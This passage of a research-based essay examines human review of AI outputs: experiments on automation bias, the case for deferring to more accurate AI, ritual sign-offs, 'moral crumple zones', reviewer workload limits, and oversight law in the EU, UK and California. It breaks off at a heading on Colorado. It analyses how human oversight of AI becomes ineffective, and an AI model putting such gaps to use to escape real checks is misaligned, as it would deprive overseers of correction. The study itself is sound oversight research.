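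Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested the effect of adding written reasons to AI recommendations in a real competition. MIT Solve, which funds social ventures, had to screen entries to a 2024 challenge on health equity. The researchers picked 48 entries at random and had GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, recommend passing or failing each one. Of the 228 evaluators, 72 were staff, reviewers or other affiliates of MIT Solve, and 156 were students or recent graduates. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone, or a recommendation with written reasons. An on-screen clock counted down two and a half minutes for each entry.

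Evaluators reached the same verdict as the AI 54% of the time when they saw no recommendation, 73% when they saw a bare recommendation, and 75% when they saw one with reasons. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from seeing a recommendation at all. On matters of opinion, such as whether an entry was good enough to deserve an outside reader's time, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. The reasons made no significant difference on factual criteria, such as whether the applicants had built a prototype. This is probably because evaluators can look up whether a prototype exists, but have nothing in the application to check a well-written opinion against.

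Much of this agreement was with good advice. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the same experiment, reports that evaluators with either kind of AI help made better decisions than evaluators without it. Adding reasons increased compliance but did not improve the decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a revised version of the paper, which concludes that written reasons suppressed "productive overrides", cases where a person rightly rejects a wrong recommendation. Evaluators who read the reasons turned down more entries that an independent expert panel would have kept.

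Some evaluators did check the AI's suggestions, and those who clicked around more when it recommended failing an entry on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it. In an interview for the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux said that experts examined the suggestions more critically than others did, and that most of the time this led them to agree with the AI.

In another experiment, Ruth Cohen and colleagues found that people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it explained itself fluently and 37.5% when it showed only a confidence score. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers later revised the paper, removing the word "persuasion" and reporting that error detection did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the four kinds of support they had tested. Explanations probably do replace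 checking for some people on some tasks, especially where checking is hard, but the evidence for a large general effect is weak.

### After many correct answers

A reviewer also learns from experience whether checking is worth the trouble. Suppose a careful check of a draft takes five minutes. If one draft in ten is wrong, a reviewer who checks everything and misses nothing finds an error about every 50 minutes. If the AI improves until one draft in a hundred is wrong, the same reviewer finds an error about every 500 minutes, which is longer than an eight-hour working day. With errors this rare, the reviewer's checks would probably become less thorough.

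In the formal model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less incentive to make an effort as the AI gets better, so a very good AI and an inattentive person may together do worse than a weaker AI and an attentive one. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a similar argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that modern AI tools fail rarely but unpredictably, which makes it expensive for an organisation to keep people checking. In both arguments the reviewer responds to incentives, as a reviewer who conceals a doubt does, but saves effort before finding anything to object to.

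The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%.

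The drop is striking for specialists doing their own job. But all the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't separate the effect of those early suggestions from the effect of seeing any suggestion. An error rate of 12 in 40 also can't be generalized to a deployed product.

### A heart-sound tool that stopped working

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) made a tool get worse while people were using it. They recruited 48 participants, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations so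 that nine of the first ten were correct, six of the next ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

Participants were right 81% of the time in the first block and would have done better by copying the tool. By the last block, their accuracy had fallen to 58%. They weren't following the tool blindly, which would have scored zero, but random guessing would have scored 50%.

The last block also suggests that people may conclude little from their own disagreements with a tool. The tool was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants contradicted it whenever they were correct, which was on 58% of the sounds. Yet afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) said without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point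 scale.

Many of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed could raise problems with a specific task but kept quiet about wider problems in the organisation. The heart-sound participants behaved similarly but had no wider doubt to withhold, since they overrode many individual outputs without suspecting that the tool had failed. A manager who sees scattered overrides and no complaints about the system therefore can't assume that staff are withholding a complaint.

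Half of the participants had to classify each sound and rate their confidence before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. Designers call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a case before an AI's answer can influence them. The researchers expected it to help, but in the last block this group got 52% correct, against 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and wide variation between them, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, and it doesn't support the idea that judging first helps.

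These participants' first answers, given before they saw the recommendation, were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. They could still tell the sounds apart, but gave up correct answers after the tool contradicted them. The researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture in the last block, but that can't explain the drop within this group, because participants gave their first answers using the same mismatched material.

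This is a problem for the view that the doubt never forms. Someone who enters "normal", sees "abnormal" and switches has formed their own view and seen that the tool disagrees. The participants' confidence in their first answers fell over the session even though their accuracy did not, and it fell sooner than their trust in the tool. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people questioned their own judgement when they should have questioned the AI's. On this reading the doubt did form, but participants directed it at themselves. Someone who has heard that a system is 96% accurate has some reason to doubt themselves, and this self-doubt can be hard to distinguish from a deliberate decision to defer.

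The setting was artificial in other ways. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information, and few real tools go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. A slower decline might be harder to notice, but a hospital has months to notice it and can track the tool's results across many patients.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Everyone in the heart-sound trial had to give an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests more directly whether people stay uncertain after seeing an AI's answer, because participants could write "I don't know" or leave the space blank. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so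 the language model they used got them wrong almost every time.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult the AI declined 6% of the time. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last three experiments (2 to 4 in the table below), some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much as an AI's draft does for a reviewer.

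| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: AI on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: AI on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: AI on request, payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: AI on request, payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: AI shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
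| 4: AI shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Some people must have given the AI's wrong answer to questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, because people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Their confidence ratings suggest that they also believed their answers. In experiment 2, which asked for ratings from 0 to 100, the unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

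Payment changed this only a little. Under the payment rule in the final experiment, people without AI lost less than one cent per question on average, while people with AI lost about six and a half cents. They would have lost nothing by declining every question. Payment led people to request less advice in experiments 2 and 3, and it raised accuracy in all three experiments when AI was available. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability, because they could still use it when motivated.

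They also argue that such heavy reliance can't have been sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. That goes too far, since the participants didn't know this. Someone who has found AI systems usually right about facts might reasonably expect them to be right about film trivia. The experiments show that having an answer available removes most expressions of uncertainty, but they don't show how much of the effect came from carelessness and how much from a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar tool. As the researchers note, nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" responses fall as much when the AI is usually right, which is a reviewer's usual situation.

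### What a final answer leaves out

Most of these experiments record people's answers but not their beliefs. A radiologist who accepts a wrong rating without doubt produces the same data as one who accepts it with misgivings. The confidence ratings in the film experiment and the first answers in the heart-sound trial help, but neither shows for certain what participants believed. A participant may give a high rating because they think an AI's answer deserves one, and a participant who switches to the tool's answer may still privately prefer their own. Researchers have to measure private belief separately from outward agreement to distinguish these cases.

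The settings make concealment an unlikely explanation of the laboratory results. An anonymous person answering film questions has no career to protect, though they may think the researchers want them to use the tool. The results show that people will sincerely adopt a machine's errors with little or no pressure, so fear isn't needed to explain a high approval rate in an office. But the experiments had no bosses, so the figures can't show how often bosses influence approvals in an office or how many of the bad approvals there are sincere.

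In an office the two explanations may also work together. Suppose reviewers have to fill in a form and face an irritated supervisor every time they override an output. A reviewer who reads closely will find errors, and must then either go through that trouble or sign something they believe is wrong. Skimming avoids both. A reviewer may skim without ever deciding to, and may truthfully tell an investigator that they saw nothing wrong. In Kuran's model, such a reviewer approves without any loss of integrity, because they have no private objection to hide. Their approval is sincere, but they might have read more closely if objecting had been easier.

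## The view that approving despite doubt is often right

A reviewer can also notice something odd in an output, think it over and approve it anyway, without being afraid of anyone. The benefits reviewer who distrusted their own 18 hunches did this. On this view, a sensible person treats any adviser with a better record than their own the same way, and a manager who pushed for more overrides would get worse decisions.

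A reviewer may lean towards "refuse" on reading the file, see that the AI's answer is "grant", and conclude that the AI is probably right. The approval they record is then what they believe, all things considered, so they aren't falsifying a preference.

### A thousand yes-or-no cases

Suppose an AI and a human reviewer each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a claimant is eligible. The AI is right in 95% of cases and the reviewer, working alone, in 80%. Their errors are independent, so the reviewer is as likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong as when it is right. A thousand cases then divide as follows.

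| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 760 | 190 | 950 |
| AI wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The reviewer and the AI disagree in 230 cases, or 23%, and the AI is right in 190 of those, or about 83%. A reviewer who knows nothing about a case except that they and the AI disagree should therefore approve. Overriding the AI whenever they disagree would correct 40 errors but introduce 190, reducing accuracy from 95% to 80%.

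But the doubts are still very informative. The 230 disputed cases contain 40 of the AI's 50 errors, an error rate of 17%, compared with 1.3% in the 770 cases where the reviewer and the AI agree. A random selection of 230 cases to recheck would contain only 11 or 12 errors. A reviewer who approves all thousand cases without mentioning any doubts has made the right choice in each disputed case, but leaves the office without its best guide to where the errors are.

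The loss is greater when several people review the same output. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and two reviewers are each right 80% of the time, with all errors independent. In 1,000 cases, both reviewers will think the AI is wrong 32 times when it is wrong and 38 times when it is right, so deferring is still slightly better. Three such reviewers will all think the AI is wrong about 26 times when it is wrong and 8 times when it is right, so their shared doubt is correct 77% of the time. Each of the three, knowing only their own doubt, would be right to defer. If none of them mentions it, they will approve an output that they would probably have rejected had they shared their doubts.

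A reviewer can also override only some of the outputs they doubt. This improves on the AI alone only if they fix more errors than they introduce, and the disputed cases contain 190 correct outputs and 40 wrong ones. A reviewer who overrides 20 of the wrong outputs breaks even if they also override 20 of the correct ones, or about one in ten. To do better, they have to be good at telling sound doubts from unsound ones.

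Extra information can make that possible. A reviewer who has a document the AI never received may be right 98% of the time. They would then disagree with the AI only 6.8% of the time, and would be right in 72% of those disputes. So the same reviewer can be right to defer when they have only a hunch and right to override the AI when they have information it lacks.

Looking for such information takes time. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) point out in *The Value of AI Advice* that advice can improve an expert's decision only when it contradicts the expert, and that experts in high-stakes work spend considerable time resolving such contradictions. If each of the 230 disputes took ten minutes to investigate, the reviewer would spend about 38 hours on them, or nearly an hour for each error found, even if the investigation caught every error. That may be a reasonable amount of time for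 a cancer diagnosis but far too much for a parking permit.

### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes

A blurred scan or an incomplete file is hard for everyone, so the convenient assumption that the AI and the reviewer err independently may not hold. The next table keeps the AI's accuracy at 95% and the reviewer's at 80%, and changes only how often the reviewer is wrong when the AI is wrong.

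| Reviewer also wrong when the AI is wrong | Cases in dispute | AI right in disputed cases | AI's errors that are in dispute | AI's error rate where the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 25% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% of the time (independent) | 23% | 83% | 80% | 1.3% |
| 60% of the time | 19% | 89% | 40% | 3.7% |
| Always | 15% | 100% | 0% | 5.9% |

As the reviewer and the AI share more mistakes, the case for deferring to the AI when they disagree gets stronger, and the reviewer's doubts become less useful for finding the AI's errors. In the last row, every doubt is mistaken. Agreement also becomes less reassuring, because more of the errors are in cases the reviewer doesn't question.

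Human and AI errors do seem to overlap in practice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten older datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos, news headlines and rearrest. In cases where one person disagreed with the AI, they compared the AI's answer with that of a second person who hadn't seen it. The second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but disagreed with it only 47% of the time when it was wrong. If human mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the second person should have been about equally accurate in both situations.

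People who combine their own view with an AI's often ignore the overlap in the evidence behind them, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. Suppose a doctor who starts at even odds looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 70%, and an AI that has read the same X-ray also gives 70%. The combined probability would be about 84% if they had used separate evidence, but it stays at 70% if both are reacting to the same grey patch. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to show that counting shared evidence twice can make a person's decisions worse even when the AI's answer contains useful information. In the model, the harm comes from weak AI systems that largely repeat what the person already knows.

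### What happened when people overrode

The arithmetic applies to an average doubt, but people might act only on their more reliable doubts, and their overrides would then improve decisions. Economists have tested this in hiring, courts and radiology, though with software much weaker than today's AI.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm marked each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The data from after the test was introduced covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires. Staff turnover was costly for these firms, where the median completed job lasted 99 days, so the researchers judged each hire by how long the person stayed.

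They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-scoring applicant while a higher-scoring one went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with job tenure 6% to 7% shorter for each standard deviation (a usual measure of spread) increase in the manager's exception rate. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't measure, those who made more should have hired people who stayed longer. In a closer comparison, greens who were passed over and then hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the reds whom managers had chosen ahead of them. The managers didn't seem to be trading tenure for productivity either, since exceptions brought no measurable gain in output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

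The data included hires but not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all declined would look like one who ignored the test. But the pattern also held in applicant pools with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs, or where managers work with the people they hire.

Bail decisions are harder to assess, because a judge who detains someone never learns how that person would have behaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) addressed this problem using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020 in a large American city where a risk score recommended release or detention. Cases were assigned to judges roughly at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low enough score. From those judges' cases,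 the researchers estimated how often defendants with such scores would miss court or be rearrested if all of them were released. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges wouldn't look inaccurate merely for being lenient.

The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. Their decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than a rule that released people at random. The judges had information that the score left out, such as notes on mental illness, but most used it poorly. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

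Judges wouldn't necessarily make more accurate decisions by simply overriding algorithms less. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Public scrutiny reduced this one kind of override, but misconduct rates barely changed, and the judges soon went back to their earlier habits.

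In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 working radiologists read past chest X-rays with and without predictions from a 2019 AI model, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced specialists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most would have done better by copying it.

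Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists moved towards the predictions, but not in the right cases. Assistance helped those who had been unsure on their own and hurt those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. It also helped when the AI's predicted probability of a condition was very low and hurt when it was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have, and treated it as independent of their own view although both came from the same X-ray.

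This supports deferring to the AI when a reviewer is unsure and the AI is confident. It gives less support to deferring by habit, because the radiologists' views contained information that the AI lacked. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85 alone and 0.88 when ideally combined with a radiologist's opinion.

### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, cites the hiring, bail and radiology research as evidence that professionals under-use AI recommendations. The usual explanations are overconfidence and errors in weighing evidence. Almog suggests that people also worry about looking unsure of themselves, since freelancers in an experiment on the job platform Upwork followed an AI's advice less when an evaluator could see them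 doing it.

This seems to contradict the experiments on automation bias, in which people adopted a machine's errors. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests how both can be true. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they mostly kept their own answer either way.

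In every 100 cases, they gained about seven correct answers by switching and lost between two and three. Always switching would have gained 21 and lost 13, a net gain of eight instead of between four and five. So these people deferred too little on average, even though they adopted a fifth of the wrong advice that contradicted them. Deferring more would have made them more accurate overall, but they would also have accepted more of the AI's errors.

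Whether people answer before seeing the AI's output probably matters too. To measure switching, the deepfake and rearrest experiments had people commit to an answer just before they saw the AI's. A reviewer who starts from a finished draft has no earlier answer to defend, so algorithm aversion may be a smaller problem in approval work than in these experiments. But some participants in the heart-sound trial gave up correct answers even after committing to them.

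### Rare errors and worn-out track records

Critics of deference object that accuracy counts every mistake equally, while organisations often introduce review to stop a few very bad ones. In the thousand cases, overriding every disputed output creates 4.75 errors for each one it fixes. But overriding is still the better policy if letting a wrong output through does more than 4.75 times as much harm as blocking a correct one. An emergency doctor who suspects a bleed on a scan that the software marked as clear would be wrong to defer to the likelier answer, because a second look does little harm and a missed bleed may kill. The same is true of a programmer who can refuse a puzzling command with only a minute's delay.

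This defence of overriding works only if people who doubt an output catch serious errors often enough. Angelova and colleagues checked whether the bail judges were accepting more minor misconduct to prevent the worst crimes. The results were similar when they counted only violent rearrests, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges' overrides were therefore not a sensible precaution against serious harm, at least not against any harm in the court records.

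The 95% figure is also open to challenge. A reviewer who defers because of the AI's record assumes that the record still applies, and in the heart-sound trial it no longer did. If the AI in the thousand cases fell from 95% to 80%, it would be right in only half of the disputes, and deferring would no longer have any advantage. Disputes would rise from 23% to 32% of cases, which ought to alert the office. But if reviewers approve every disputed output without comment, the override rate stays at zero. This is a strong reason to record the doubt even when approving is correct.

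### Reviewers who beat the machine

The averages also obscure the people who override well. About 10% of the bail judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges and for similar-looking defendants, so they seem to have done better because of how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, treats the finding as suggestive because the sample had only 62 judges.

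More recent evidence supports this view. In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI, and some of those 24 may have been lucky.

A rule that everyone must defer would waste these people's judgement, but an organisation would struggle to write a rule that exempts them. The accurate judges didn't differ significantly from the rest in experience, education or political affiliation. The only clear predictor was that former police officers were less likely to be among them. Even with hundreds of cases each, the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones. Reviewers have the same difficulty judging themselves. Nine in ten of these judges would have been wrong to believe they were the exception, and few offices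 keep the outcome data they would need to find out.

### As the AI gets better

Evidence from a hiring questionnaire, a points-based risk score and a 2019 image model is a weak guide to how often people would improve on a current AI system. But arithmetic can indicate what to expect if the AI improves and the reviewer doesn't. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer is still right 80% of the time, and their errors remain independent, they would disagree on about 206 of every thousand cases. The AI would be right in 198 of those disputes (96%) and wrong in eight. Those eight would be 80% of the AI's mistakes, but the reviewer would raise about 25 mistaken doubts for every sound one.

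Calling in a second person also becomes less useful as the AI gets more accurate. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person breaks any tie. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, and needed the second person in between 22% and 49% of cases. But the AI in those datasets was right only 77% of the time. In the thousand cases with the AI that is right 95% of the time, a second reviewer who is right 80% of the time would settle 184 of the 230 disputes correctly, for an overall accuracy of 94.4%, slightly below the 95% from approving everything.

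Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their model. As the AI improves, a person using its advice may at first do better than either would alone, but if people don't learn to use the advice better, the AI alone eventually outperforms them. Agarwal and colleagues already recommend giving most X-ray cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, and few to a radiologist who sees its predictions. So the better a reviewer's reasons for deferring to the AI, the less their approval adds to the decision. An employer may still want the approval for other purposes. Berger and colleagues mention in passing that the law can hold a human expert accountable but not an algorithm.

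## The view that the sign-off mainly serves rules and blame

An employer may want a reviewer's approval even if the reviewer never catches an error. A law or a customer's contract may require a human decision, or an insurer may refuse to cover an unsupervised process. On the institutional view, organisations keep the approval step for reasons like these, and would keep it whatever the reviewer thought of the outputs. The result can be a ritual sign-off, in which reviewers still sign but their approval no longer affects what happens when outputs are wrong.

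This explanation can apply even when reviewers aren't frightened, careless or deferential. In the benefits office where overrides went to a folder that nobody opened, the reviewer noticed all 20 errors, but all 20 wrong letters still went out. This view also explains why an employer would keep paying for a step that changes nothing, since the signature has value to people outside the office.

### Structures kept for appearances

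In the classic account, published in 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why organisations adopt the same departments, job titles and procedures even where nobody has shown that these improve the work. They argued that outsiders treat certain structures as signs of a properly run organisation, so having them brings funding, licences and trust. But following the official procedures exactly may get in the way of the work. Organisations therefore let their everyday practice differ from the procedures, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and avoid close inspections that would expose the gap. Schools, which they also studied, check carefully that teachers hold the right certificates but rarely check what happens in the classroom.

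A company's policy might similarly describe a trained reviewer with full power to reject an AI's output, while its work schedule allows that reviewer ten seconds per case. This can continue without anyone lying, because the manager trusts the reviewer to check, the reviewer trusts the software company to have tested its product, and the software company relies on its customers' reviewers to catch whatever the tests missed. If Meyer and Rowan are right, such a company will carefully record who approved what but keep poor records of how many approved outputs were wrong.

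The theory fits best where mistakes cost the organisation little. A benefits office that wrongly refuses a claim, for example, loses nothing unless the claimant appeals. But a bank that makes bad loans on an AI's advice loses its own money, so it soon has a reason to find out whether its reviewers are useful.

### The moral crumple zone

When an approved output causes harm, the file contains the reviewer's name. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. She argued that the nearest human in an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Naito (2026) summarises the idea in *Flow-by-Flow* as a person taking on responsibility without keeping meaningful control.

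Elish's main cases come from before modern AI. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a valve the signal to close. The operators thought it meant that the valve had closed, but the valve had stuck open. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, had to take over. In both cases many people blamed the operators. Elish accepts that operators make mistakes, but argues that engineers and managers created the conditions for these.

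A reviewer who must clear 200 drafts a day is in a similar position. If a wrong refusal becomes a scandal, the office can truthfully say that a trained person approved it. That statement is useful to the office even if the review has never stopped an error.

An office that uses the review to shift blame may have introduced it in good faith and discovered this use only after something went wrong. Public blame can differ from legal liability. The lawsuits over nH Predict, an algorithm that insurers allegedly used to cut off nursing care, target the companies, not individual reviewers. Researchers have used mock juries to study how people divide the blame. A reviewer who expects to be blamed has a strong motive to check carefully, but one with neither the time nor the information for a real check can't act on that motive except by rejecting nearly everything or leaving the job.

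### Review as a reason to allow the system

Green's critique is about the stage before any harm, when a government decides whether to use an algorithm. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting for its biases. He concludes that relying on human oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use, and lets the agency and the software company avoid harder questions about whether it should be in use.

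A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision illustrates the second step. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing, although its maker kept the formula secret. The court relied partly on judges' discretion to weigh the score against other information. That discretion helped make the score acceptable, even though it was a weak safeguard if those judges used it as poorly as most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' research.

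In a related complaint about AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues argue that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

Green's argument depends on what the government would have done without the oversight policy. If it would have rejected the algorithm, the promise of human review led it to adopt a bad system. If it would have used the algorithm without review, even a weak reviewer might have prevented some harm. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit this evidence to public review.

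### More drafts than hours

Review can also become a formality against everyone's wishes, simply because there are too many outputs. Naito expresses the limit as an inequality. Let *V* be the number of outputs that need review in a given period, *L* the time a proper check of one output takes, and *C* the reviewer time available. Reviewers can properly check everything only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Suppose a benefits office has ten reviewers who can each spend seven hours a day checking drafts. A proper check takes five minutes, so together they can check 840 drafts a day. The office starts with 600 drafts a day, and the number grows by 30% a year because claimants have begun using AI to write applications. 5% of the drafts are wrong, and a proper check catches every error. Once there are more than 840 drafts a day, the reviewers check 840 chosen at random and approve the rest unread.

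| Year | Drafts a day | Minutes available per draft | Share properly checked | Errors caught a day | Errors missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 7.0 | 100% | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 780 | 5.4 | 100% | 39 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,014 | 4.1 | 83% | 42 | 9 |
| 5 | 2,228 | 1.9 | 38% | 42 | 69 |
| 10 | 8,271 | 0.5 | 10% | 42 | 372 |

These reviewers are honest, skilled and willing to object, and they catch as many errors in year 10 as in year 2. But the override rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the AI. Naito makes a similar point about feedback, arguing that institutions respond only to the errors they observe.

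Hiring more reviewers only delays the point at which the work exceeds the available time. With ten reviewers, that happens after about 1.3 years, and each doubling of the staff delays it by another 2.6 years. Naito calculates that even a permanent 95% cut in the workload would delay it by only 11.4 years at this growth rate. Slowing the growth helps more in the long run, so Naito proposes limiting how much material enters review.

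A more accurate AI would reduce the harm from unread approvals. But by year 10 the error rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.4% to keep wrong drafts at the original 30 a day. That daily count may not be the right measure, since the office would also be deciding almost 14 times as many claims.

Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit material, such as patents, court filings and academic papers. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital whose doctors use AI on their own patients doesn't face this kind of growth, because the number of patients sets the number of outputs, and benefit claims couldn't grow by 30% a year forever either.

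AI agents already work faster than the people reviewing them and have no such natural limit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of groups of agents.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers become more lenient under time pressure. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after certain promotions. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

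If an organisation controls both its caseload and its staffing, a shortage of reviewing time is partly its own choice. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If that average is right, they spent about 100 hours in all, and no surge of submissions forced the insurer to plan for so little review. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 80 doctors working full time for the two months.

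### What the law requires of a real review

Several governments now have rules aimed at empty sign-offs, but most of these rules are very recent or not yet in force.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines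 introduces new rules*. The new date for systems in the fields above is 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

Article 14 is mostly about what an overseer *can* do. A company could satisfy much of it with a well-designed override button that its reviewers have no time to use, although a regulator could object that the article requires oversight to be effective.

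Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains that the rules on automated decisions don't cover a case that a human reviews with the discretion to alter the result. A company therefore has fewer duties if its review is real, and also if the review is a sham that nobody detects. The Information Commissioner's Office tries to close this gap by testing whether the reviewer has authority, discretion, competence and real influence before the decision applies. In March 2026 it consulted on updated draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, which covers how an organisation can tell whether its decisions count as solely automated.

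The ICO also contacted more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, found that they often relied solely on the tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict this, though some of the employers may simply have misunderstood the law.

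California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, create a similar incentive because they exempt systems whose outputs go through a human reviewer who meets a three-part test. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, the reviewer has to understand what the output means and how to use it, consider it together with other relevant information, and be free to reach a different decision.

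### Colorado's presumption

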